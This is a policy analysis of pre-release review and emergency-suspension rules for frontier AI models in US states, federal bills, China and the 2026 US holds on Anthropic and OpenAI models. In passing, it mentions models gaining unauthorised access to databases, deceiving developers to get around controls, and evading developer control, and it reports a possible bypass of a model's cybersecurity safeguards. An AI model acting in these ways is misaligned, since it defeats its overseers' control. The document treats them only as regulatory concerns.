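A duty to report can also change what developers do. A developer that must summarise its risk assessments, and faces a penalty for materially false statements, can't easily skip the tests and claim to have run them. Customers and journalists may also notice a report that lacks detail. The strength of this pressure depends on how much they care, and the fines add little. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any large developer.

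The main objection is that a report filed on release day comes too late to stop the release. This objection applies fully to California and New York, where the first document about a particular model may be published with the model itself. The EU gets notice much earlier, but that notice is mostly about computing power, and evidence about the model's dangers may arrive three weeks after release. So none of the three authorities can be sure of getting the safety results in time to act on them before release.

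How much this objection matters depends on how the model is released. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the Commission can read the report late and still have the model withdrawn, which limits the harm to what happens before then. Withdrawal does little once a developer has published a model's parameters, so the objection seems close to decisive for open-weight models.

The first year of SB 53 hasn't settled the argument. Singer, Bateman and colleagues still treat some basic matters as choices for California: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and mention models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such cases might go unreported because, under the statute, a break-in that causes no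 death, injury or catastrophic harm counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, so the public has seen little of the evidence the law was supposed to produce.

Requiring every developer to file its full model report seven days before release, with no approval needed, would meet much of the objection. Alder would release on 8 February and Birch on 15 February, so the order would stay the same, and there would still be no queue. An authority with the power to stop a release would have a week to use it. This would be a short standstill, and it would do little good if nobody had time to read the reports. It would also require a rule about when a report counts as complete, or developers would file early drafts to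 start the seven days sooner.

Officials in New York and California are now looking at measures beyond reporting. In September 2026 Governor Hochul said New York was considering emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). California passed two laws on AI auditors the same month, but companies don't need an audit to do business there (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Illinois will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027.

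Newsom went further on 18 November, with recommendations that included independent testing during training, development and deployment, state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and limits on AI systems that design their own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The testing would be a standstill only if developers had to pass it before release, which the recommendations as reported don't specify.

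## Review before release in China and in American bills

Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a government review before they open a chatbot to the public. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed several forms of federal review, but most of these proposals would let a developer release a model while the government is still deciding.

### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots, and the regulator expects providers to register them before launch. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and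 use it internally without registering it.

The provider first tests its own model. Technical requirements from February 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination. At least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The provider sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords and a description of its training data. Provincial officials test the model and pass the file to the national office for a decision.

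The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review. Older rules on registering algorithms give officials 30 working days once the file is complete, but the provider must keep waiting if they are late. Providers commonly report that the whole process takes several months.

Several rivals, including Baidu, SenseTime and the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu, opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023. Baidu had presented its chatbot in March, before Baichuan's founders had announced their company, but had since offered it only to a limited group of users. Approving the companies as a group therefore removed most of the head start Baidu might have had with the general public, much as a common release date would. Officials may not have intended this, since the rules were two weeks old and the first applications may simply have been ready at the same time.

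Alibaba presented its model in April but had to wait until 13 September to open it to the public, 13 days after Baidu.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total has grown since. By the end of 2024, another 105 applications had gone through a simpler local procedure because they ran on a model that someone else had already registered.

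### The Senate bill of 2024

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the closest American counterpart, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a new under secretary. The bill lapsed 15 days after its introduction, when that Congress ended, but it describes pre-release review in more detail than its successors.

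The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are accessible to users in the United States and are either general-purpose or designed for work in areas such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. It defines release as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its parameters, so it does not restrict internal use. Unlike California's law, the bill makes no exception for outside testers, so sharing a model with them might count as a release.

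The office designs an evaluation, and the developer runs it on its own model. The evaluation measures how much the model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without a frontier model. The office cannot require tests for anything else, so the evaluation would not cover a model's tendency to escape its developer's control unless it showed up as one of those risks.

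The developer then sends the office a written notice with its results. The under secretary can choose to open a review, in which the office scores the results against standard rubrics and can ask for more material. This should be quicker than testing a model from scratch, but it relies heavily on the developer having tested honestly.

The review must end within 90 days after the under secretary accepts the notice. The bill neither defines acceptance nor limits how long it may take, so an official who finds a notice incomplete can delay the start of the 90 days. After the review, the office has five days to report the result. If it finds that the developer hasn't done enough to reduce the risks, the under secretary may prohibit release, with an explanation.

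If developers had to wait for the result, the leader would lose up to 95 days, about twice a typical seven-week lead. The developers would stay in the same order if the office reviewed them all at the same pace, but the under secretary could review Alder's model without reviewing Birch's.

#### Priority for second reviews

A developer whose model the office prohibits can appeal to the secretary of commerce, who has 90 days to decide. It can also ask for a second review, which the office must finish within 90 days of receiving the request. The under secretary must "give priority" to these second reviews, which is a true priority rule, though its effect depends on what "priority" means.

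Suppose the office has one team and developers must wait for its decision. It accepts Alder's notice on day 0 and Birch's on day 21. On day 90 it prohibits Alder's model and starts reviewing Birch's, which it must finish by day 111. On day 100 Alder asks for a second review. If the team sets Birch's review aside to do Alder's, Alder may not have an answer until day 190, and Birch waits even longer behind a model the office has already prohibited. If the team finishes Birch's review first, Birch has its decision by day 111. The second order fits better with Birch's deadline, but no clause settles which review comes first.

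There is a reasonable case for the priority, since the team already knows the model and a developer that has repaired a fault shouldn't have to queue behind every newcomer. But the priority also reduces the consequences of failing, so developers have less reason to find faults themselves before they file.

#### The missing standstill

The bill doesn't expressly contain a standstill, although all of this reads like one. Section 9 forbids anyone to release a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, but it doesn't cover a model still under review. Section 8 requires a developer to evaluate its model and give notice, but sets no waiting period between notice and release. On the plain text, Alder could give notice and release its model on the same day.

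The wording of S. 5616 suggests that review must come before release. The relevant subsection is headed "Pre-Deployment review" and describes the developer throughout as a person "seeking to deploy" a model, which would make little sense if the review started after release. But the bill does not expressly forbid release during the review, whereas merger law expressly forbids companies to close a deal during the waiting period. American courts are also reluctant to infer a ban when breaking it could lead to prison, and knowingly releasing a prohibited model carries a sentence of up to ten years.

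The secretary of commerce could close the gap, because Section 8 allows regulations that set timelines for its requirements. A regulation requiring notice at least 95 days before release would work as a standstill. A developer that ignored it would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, though the largest companies could easily afford that. The secretary could also set a shorter period or none.

Without such a regulation, Alder's model could be in use for up to 95 days before the office prohibited it. That would be too late for an open-weight model, which is odd because the bill's definition explicitly includes open-source release.

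The bill also doesn't treat a missed deadline as approval, but it doesn't extend any bar on selling the model either. American courts often let an agency act late when a statute names no penalty for lateness, so the office could perhaps still prohibit a model on day 120, but the developer could sell it until then.

### A duty to take part in testing

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 (S. 2938), contains the express bar on release that S. 5616 lacks, but lifts it for advanced AI systems whose developers take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers must also give the department what it asks for, which may include code, training data and the model's parameters. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in S. 5616.

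The programme tests systems, partly by having expert teams try to break their safeguards, and gives the developer a formal report. It doesn't approve or reject systems and has no deadline. A developer that has joined and answered every request may therefore release its model while the tests are still running, or even after the model does badly on them.

A slow department could still hold up a release, because the bill does not define "participate". If the department decided that a developer participates only once its tests are complete, the bill would become a standstill with no time limit. The department could also send Alder a long list of requests and Birch a short one, and Alder would be out of compliance until it had answered. The ban on release could also apply to every developer before there is a programme to join, because it has no separate starting date and the department would have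 90 days after enactment to set up the programme.

Hawley's bill is partly meant to gather evidence for a stricter one. Within 360 days the secretary of energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much broader 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* act, includes a title whose section headings are nearly the same as those in Hawley's bill.

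### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers to publish a report on each new model before or at release, as California does, but would not make them wait for a review. If security requires a confidential release to a few users, the developer could send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later.

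The bill divides developers into three tiers. The first includes anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. As in New York, large developers must register before they develop or release models. They must also hire an auditor every year.

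Very large developers must also retain a licensed verifier, a private organisation that assesses their precautions continuously and reports at least every six months. Releases don't require a verifier's approval, so a shortage of verifiers wouldn't create a queue. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

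The secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. The risk must be present or impending, and it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary can act in two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding. It takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after at most 45 days.
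- A final order needs a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on fresh findings.

A developer may release its model while the government is deciding whether to act, unless a provisional order names that developer. It then has to stop while the secretary decides on a final order, but its rivals can carry on.

Forty-five days is nearly all of a typical seven-week lead. If a final order follows on the last day, the developer stands still for 135 days, even without a renewal. It can't avoid this by releasing a successor, because an order normally also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or parameters. Rivals' independently trained models would need separate orders. The secretary could issue them but isn't required to treat two equally dangerous models alike.

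Delay by the government favours the developer here. Suppose Alder receives a provisional order on day 0 and applies for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The secretary has until day 40 to rule and until day 45 to issue a final order. If the secretary rules late, the provisional order lapses on day 45, and the secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. The secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If Alder applied on day 0 instead, it would get a ruling by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse a week after that unless a final order replaced it.

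Apart from constitutional claims, nobody can challenge a provisional order in court until a final one exists. A lawsuit against a final order doesn't automatically suspend it, and the judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The secretary can therefore hold back one developer for up to 45 days with almost no outside check. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

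### Anthropic's draft and the role of the judge

Under Anthropic's October 2026 draft, the secretary of commerce would lose that power. Even after concluding that a model posed an imminent risk, the department would need an order from a federal judge, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The process would begin with an independent evaluator, registered with the department and paid by the developer. If the evaluator found an imminent risk of the listed kinds, it would have 72 hours from the end of its assessment to tell the department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department would then have to make its own determination and go to court. Until a judge issued an order, the developer could release the model or keep selling it. An order issued even a few days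 after the release of an open-weight model would be pointless.

The draft's high threshold drew most of the public criticism. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill a few people, or one used for fraud, would escape intervention. The complaint about deaths applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The complaint about fraud applies more to Anthropic's draft, which counts only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The House bill adds, among other things, theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

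The speed of the process probably depends more on what a judge would have to decide. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects reactions from people who had read the text. Nathan Calvin, one of the harshest critics, said that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would owe the department's view no deference. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer, with no matching instruction for the other side. If Calvin's reading is right, a contested case could easily take weeks.

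Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he defends its caution. He argues that an emergency power is the part of such a law that a president could most easily abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some reason to worry about such abuse, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June, according to CNA.

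Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the company wants courts to be able to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and that the threshold must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He added that the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. This seems to conflict with the reported clause barring every other agency from suspending a model, and the final wording would have to specify which prevails.

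Mowshowitz replies that the workplace comparison counts against the draft, because in workplace cases a judge can order an immediate stop without first hearing the employer. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier models can't be undone.

Both sides have a point, and their disagreement is partly about the race between developers. An order that stops one developer for six weeks can put a rival ahead, so an official who may issue one alone has a great deal of power over who wins. Requiring a judge's approval reduces the risk of favouritism but leaves a dangerous model in use for longer. A short suspension by the secretary, followed within days by a hearing before a judge, would address much of both concerns. The FRONTIER Act is close to this, but the department itself holds the hearing, and judges have no role until the final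 order.

### Where the proposals stand

None of the American proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since it was introduced and referred there on the same day. Anthropic's proposed bill was still "an early, private draft" on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The News International reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

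The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committees will have to start over.

| Regime | Release while a decision is pending | If the authority is late | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's registration | Barred for public services | The provider keeps waiting | In force since August 2023 |
| S. 5616 | Allowed after evaluation and notice, unless a regulation sets a waiting period | No stated consequence | Lapsed in January 2025 |
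| S. 2938 | Allowed for developers that take part in testing | There is no approval to wait for | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Allowed, unless a provisional order covers the model | The provisional order lapses | Referred to House committees in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Allowed until a judge orders a suspension | The model stays in use | Not introduced as of early November 2026 |

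If passed, either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft would also displace much of the state law on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the targets. None of those laws delays releases, so displacing them would have little effect on which developer finishes first. Displacing state law would matter more if a state were about to adopt a standstill. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as preventing states from suspending models even to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe.

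### Does licensing favour incumbents?

A common objection to any approval system is that it protects companies already in the market. A developer must pay specialists to run the required tests and lawyers to prepare the file, whether it has ten million customers or none. Waiting also costs money. If a start-up spends $1 million a day on staff and computers, a 95-day review costs it $95 million before its first sale. An established rival with the same expenses also waits 95 days, but its older model brings in money in the meantime. The review doesn't change the order in which the two finish, but the start-up may run out of cash.

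Delays can also be unequal because some companies have more experience with the authority. Under S. 5616 the clock starts only when the under secretary accepts a notice, and a company filing its fifth notice is more likely to get it right than one filing its first. An entrant that needed three weeks to correct its notice would lose a three-week lead.

S. 5616 states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". It also allows the government's AI Safety Institute to give developers technical assistance and advice on reducing risks. That would help with the fixed costs, but the institute is not required to provide it, and the $50 million the bill authorises is for the review office.

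Size thresholds are the more common response. Rep. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from his office, also presents the tiers as the basis of the Act's requirements.

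How well a threshold protects entrants depends on what it measures. S. 5616 measures only computation, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A ten-person company that adapts a very large open-weight model could therefore face the same evaluation and notice requirements as the company that trained it. The FRONTIER Act adds revenue and spending thresholds, and a developer must meet both to enter the large tier. A start-up that has spent $4.5 billion over three years but earned only $20 million stays out of that tier. It would probably fall under the framework on which Anthropic based its draft. According to Baker Botts, that framework covers developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

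Exemptions can miss dangerous models. A small company can build one, and a threshold measured in computing operations becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because developers need less computation for the same ability. The FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. Its emergency orders cover all frontier developers regardless of revenue, but not developers whose models stay under 10²⁶ operations.

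Under a standstill, an exemption can also let a small developer overtake the leader. The first model to reach the public would then be one that nobody had reviewed, though legislators may welcome the added competition. Where no one has to wait, as under the FRONTIER Act, exempting small developers saves them money but does not change the order of release. The objection about incumbents is weaker there because the remaining burden is mainly the cost of audits, reports and fees.

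Deadlines protect entrants more directly, because a start-up that knows how long it must wait can plan for the delay and raise enough money to survive it. S. 5616 sets a 90-day deadline, but the protection is incomplete because the office has no deadline for accepting a notice. Most of that gap would close if a notice counted as accepted after, say, five days unless the office listed what was missing.

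China offers a little evidence on how an approval system treats newcomers. The first group of companies approved included Baichuan, which was a few months old, while Alibaba had to wait. This is evidence against the idea that approval always favours established companies, although one group of approvals under a new rule can't show much about the long run. The simpler procedure for applications that run on registered models may instead favour developers that already have approval, because it lets small companies launch sooner only if they become customers of one.

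## The American review window and the holds of June and July 2026

No American law requires a developer to wait before releasing a model, but in June and July 2026 the federal government kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models from the public for about two weeks or more. It stopped Anthropic with an export-control directive, while OpenAI limited its release at the government's request. Officials were still designing the voluntary review scheme that President Trump had ordered on 2 June.

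### What the executive order provides

Executive Order 14409 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the text published by the White House, they had to develop classified tests and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

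- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to trusted partners
- work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access

Public release comes after these steps. The 30-day cap applies only to the government's access. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's director to decide whether a model is covered, and no limit on how long the trusted partners may have exclusive access to it.

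The order's text doesn't create a standstill. It gives officials no power to approve or reject the model when the 30 days end, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. A developer could release its model on day 10 without breaking any rule in the order.

The order has no priority rule either. If Alder and Birch offered their models in the same week, officials could examine Alder's first, Birch's first, or both at once if they had the staff. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer waiting behind a rival could not rely on it in court.

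#### From 90 days to 30

Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a draft of the order on 20 May, including the voluntary framework. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30 days and adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

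The length of the review window matters most to a leader whose rival is outside the scheme. Suppose the leader has a typical lead of seven weeks (49 days), and its trusted partners get the model two weeks before the public does. With a 14-day window, the leader releases to the public after 28 days and keeps a 21-day lead. A 30-day window cuts that lead to 5 days, and a 90-day window puts the leader 55 days behind.

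This assumes that the window opens when the model is finished. A developer could instead run its own final tests during the same 30 days, but since August officials have reportedly discouraged this by asking for models as close to public release as possible. Later submission lets officials examine a model closer to the one customers will use, but it leaves the developer with less to do while it waits.

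### The directive of 12 June

Late on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit seeking government records about the review scheme. The company switched off both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality in that time. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

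Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Its account deserves some caution because it had an obvious interest in making the weakness look small.

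Anthropic suggested that the directive might rest on a "misunderstanding", according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), but it said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

The directive was an order to stop, since both models were already in use, and it applied to one developer. It also went further than a normal ban on release, because some of Anthropic's researchers lost access to the company's newest models. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

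On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted partners that government agencies had designated. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) that the shutdown lasted 19 days, which implies that general access returned around 1 July.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

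OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready for outside users by late June, but at the government's request the company gave it only to selected organisations until the public launch on 9 July. De Mooy describes this stage as lasting two weeks, so it must have begun around 25 June. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit the model to partners that officials had vetted. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

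Here is who could use each model during the two holds:

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to about 25 June | Suspended | Suspended | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Suspended | Trusted partners | Vetted partners |
| About 1 to 8 July | Public | Controls lifted | Vetted partners |
| From 9 July | Public | Controls lifted | Public |

OpenAI agreed to wait, but about two weeks earlier the government had given its main competitor 90 minutes to comply. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they expect resisting to hurt them more. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that executives have said skipping the government's review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards. The title of the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI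 Cybersecurity Order: A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications* (2026) indicates a similar view of the executive order itself.

So the wait was legally voluntary, but it is much less clear how voluntary it was in practice. An adviser to a developer in OpenAI's position would have had to point out that the government could impose a worse delay at short notice.

### The effect on who was first

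The holds probably changed who was ahead for a few weeks at most. Fable 5 was already on sale when the directive arrived, so Anthropic lost use of the model but kept its earlier release date. Fable 5 was practically tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, but Anthropic could not sell its model for the rest of June, while OpenAI could.

The limit on GPT-5.6 then gave Anthropic some of that time back. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 25 June, the model would have been on sale for about six days while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Instead, Fable 5 returned about eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6. Officials may not have intended this effect, and OpenAI might have chosen a staged release anyway.

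The difference was even smaller for the trusted partners. They regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, within a day or so of GPT-5.6 becoming available to its selected users.

A 19-day hold will usually leave the leading developer in front, because a typical lead is seven weeks. These two companies were much closer than that, so the directive could have mattered considerably more if OpenAI had been free to launch GPT-5.6 in June.

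Neither hold applied to Chinese developers. In July, the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and investors became less confident that the American lead would last, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The holds can explain only a small part of this, since 19 days is roughly a sixth of the usual gap between open and closed models.

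#### Customers and revenue

There is little evidence that customers switched. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, just after the suspension, so some customers who left in June may have stayed away. But the slowdown could also have had other causes, such as stronger competition from OpenAI's models.

A sudden suspension may also do damage that doesn't show up in one quarter's results. According to De Mooy, every customer that built on Anthropic's models learned that the government could switch off a critical supplier without warning. That gives a bank or hospital a reason to keep a second supplier ready, which would make it easier to leave Anthropic the next time. Some software companies support the lawsuit over the rules. The head of Legion, which sells AI-powered litigation software to lawyers, backed Protect Democracy's request for a preliminary injunction in *Declaration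 of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026).

### Who chooses the early users

The government argues for trusted partners on the grounds that defenders need a head start to repair software before attackers get the same model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better access to defensive tools.

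In July the White House also launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate work on software flaws. The clearinghouse makes early access more useful, because a flaw that one partner finds may affect thousands of other organisations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to officials choosing his company's customers. The administration says in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". But Altman's objection has some force even if officials act in good faith, because any list of early users gives those on it an advantage. A software company that gets a model two weeks before its competitor can use the time to build products as well as to fix flaws.

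If developers alone decide who gets the model, they have a reason to favour their best-paying customers, even though a small water utility may need it more than any of them. Officials may also know about threats that a developer doesn't.

The records that the government has refused to release give some idea of how it chooses partners. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government identified 28 of them as emails or letters telling AI companies which partners it had cleared. These are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

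This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which to accept. If so, officials have a veto rather than a free choice, which somewhat weakens Altman's objection. But an organisation that isn't already a customer may then have no way onto the list, however badly it needs early access.

About 100 organisations had access by early August, and De Mooy criticises the lack of published criteria for joining them. She calls the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability, and expects researchers and smaller firms to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. This would conflict with the scheme's aim of getting software repaired, since hospitals and banks depend heavily on open-source code.

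Officials could publish the criteria while keeping each customer list confidential. They could announce, for example, that they give priority to operators of essential services and to people who maintain widely used software.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework, and an official implied that it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

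On 30 October the government refused to release a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and cited national security among its reasons, Bot Mutiny reports. The exemption it used applies only to properly classified information, so the government has apparently changed its position and now treats at least part of the framework as classified.

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), unnamed sources described the following terms:

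- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review.
- Employees' access to a model is limited during the 30-day review. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

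Few people have seen the document these reports describe. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says that companies could not scan or photograph it at the meeting, and that those involved were essentially relying on memory. Other newspapers also reported the exemption for open-weight models, but they too cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions, possibly the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

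#### The exemption for open-weight models

If the reports are right, the 30-day wait applies to only some competitors. According to Ramkumar, the framework seems most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. The three likely participants would keep their order among themselves, but each could lose ground to a company outside the scheme.

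The Straits Times reports that the exemption extends to Chinese open-weight models and describes it as a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Moonshot wait, though it could have covered American developers of open-weight models.

The exemption may help open-weight developers less than it appears to. Customers may come to treat a completed government review as a mark of approval, as some people warned in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that work with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit one for review. Open-weight developers may gain a few weeks but lose cautious customers such as banks and government agencies.

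#### Limits on the developer's own use

The reported limit on employees' access could matter more than the delay to release. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their new model while the government evaluates it. Researchers would then have to work on the next model without full use of the new one for up to 30 days.

The wording that Axios reported could also mean that the limit applies only to the copy officials examine. The developer could then keep using its own copies and would lose very little. Only the framework's text can settle this, and the difference is large for a company that uses AI heavily in its research.

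#### Large companies and small ones

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps the companies that have read the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the government comments on a draft, so they could influence terms that smaller competitors had never seen. They also have a better idea of what officials want in a submission, which could save them days of questions.

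But most small developers probably won't have to wait, because the framework covers only state-of-the-art models. The secrecy would hurt a small developer most when it catches up with the leaders. It might learn shortly before a planned launch that the government expects 30 days of access, while its larger rivals had built those days into their schedules months earlier.

Even the participants lacked some of this information in September. People familiar with the framework told Axios that it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model, and which models counted as covered. One source described the definition as the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

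### Calls for published thresholds and deadlines

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion and on each company's relationship with them. She wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model.

De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could likewise publish a threshold based on computing power or general categories of ability, and still classify the tests. She recognises that computing power alone is a poor measure of danger, so she would use it only to select models for closer examination.

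A developer could avoid the wait by designing a model to fall just below a published threshold. A secret threshold makes this harder, but it also prevents honest developers from planning for a review, and the companies with the closest contacts in government are best able to learn it informally.

De Mooy also wants each review to have a maximum length, with release by default when the time runs out. The order's limit of "up to thirty days" doesn't achieve this because, as she notes of GPT-5.6, nobody had defined when the period started, what justified an extension or what happened at the end. Under her proposal, officials who wanted to restrict a model for longer would have to identify their legal authority and give reasons, and the developer could appeal to another part of government.

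Default release could let a dangerous model through if the reviewers ran out of time. But the June directive shows that the government has an emergency power for such cases, at least against closed models, so default release would be less risky than if the review were the only protection.

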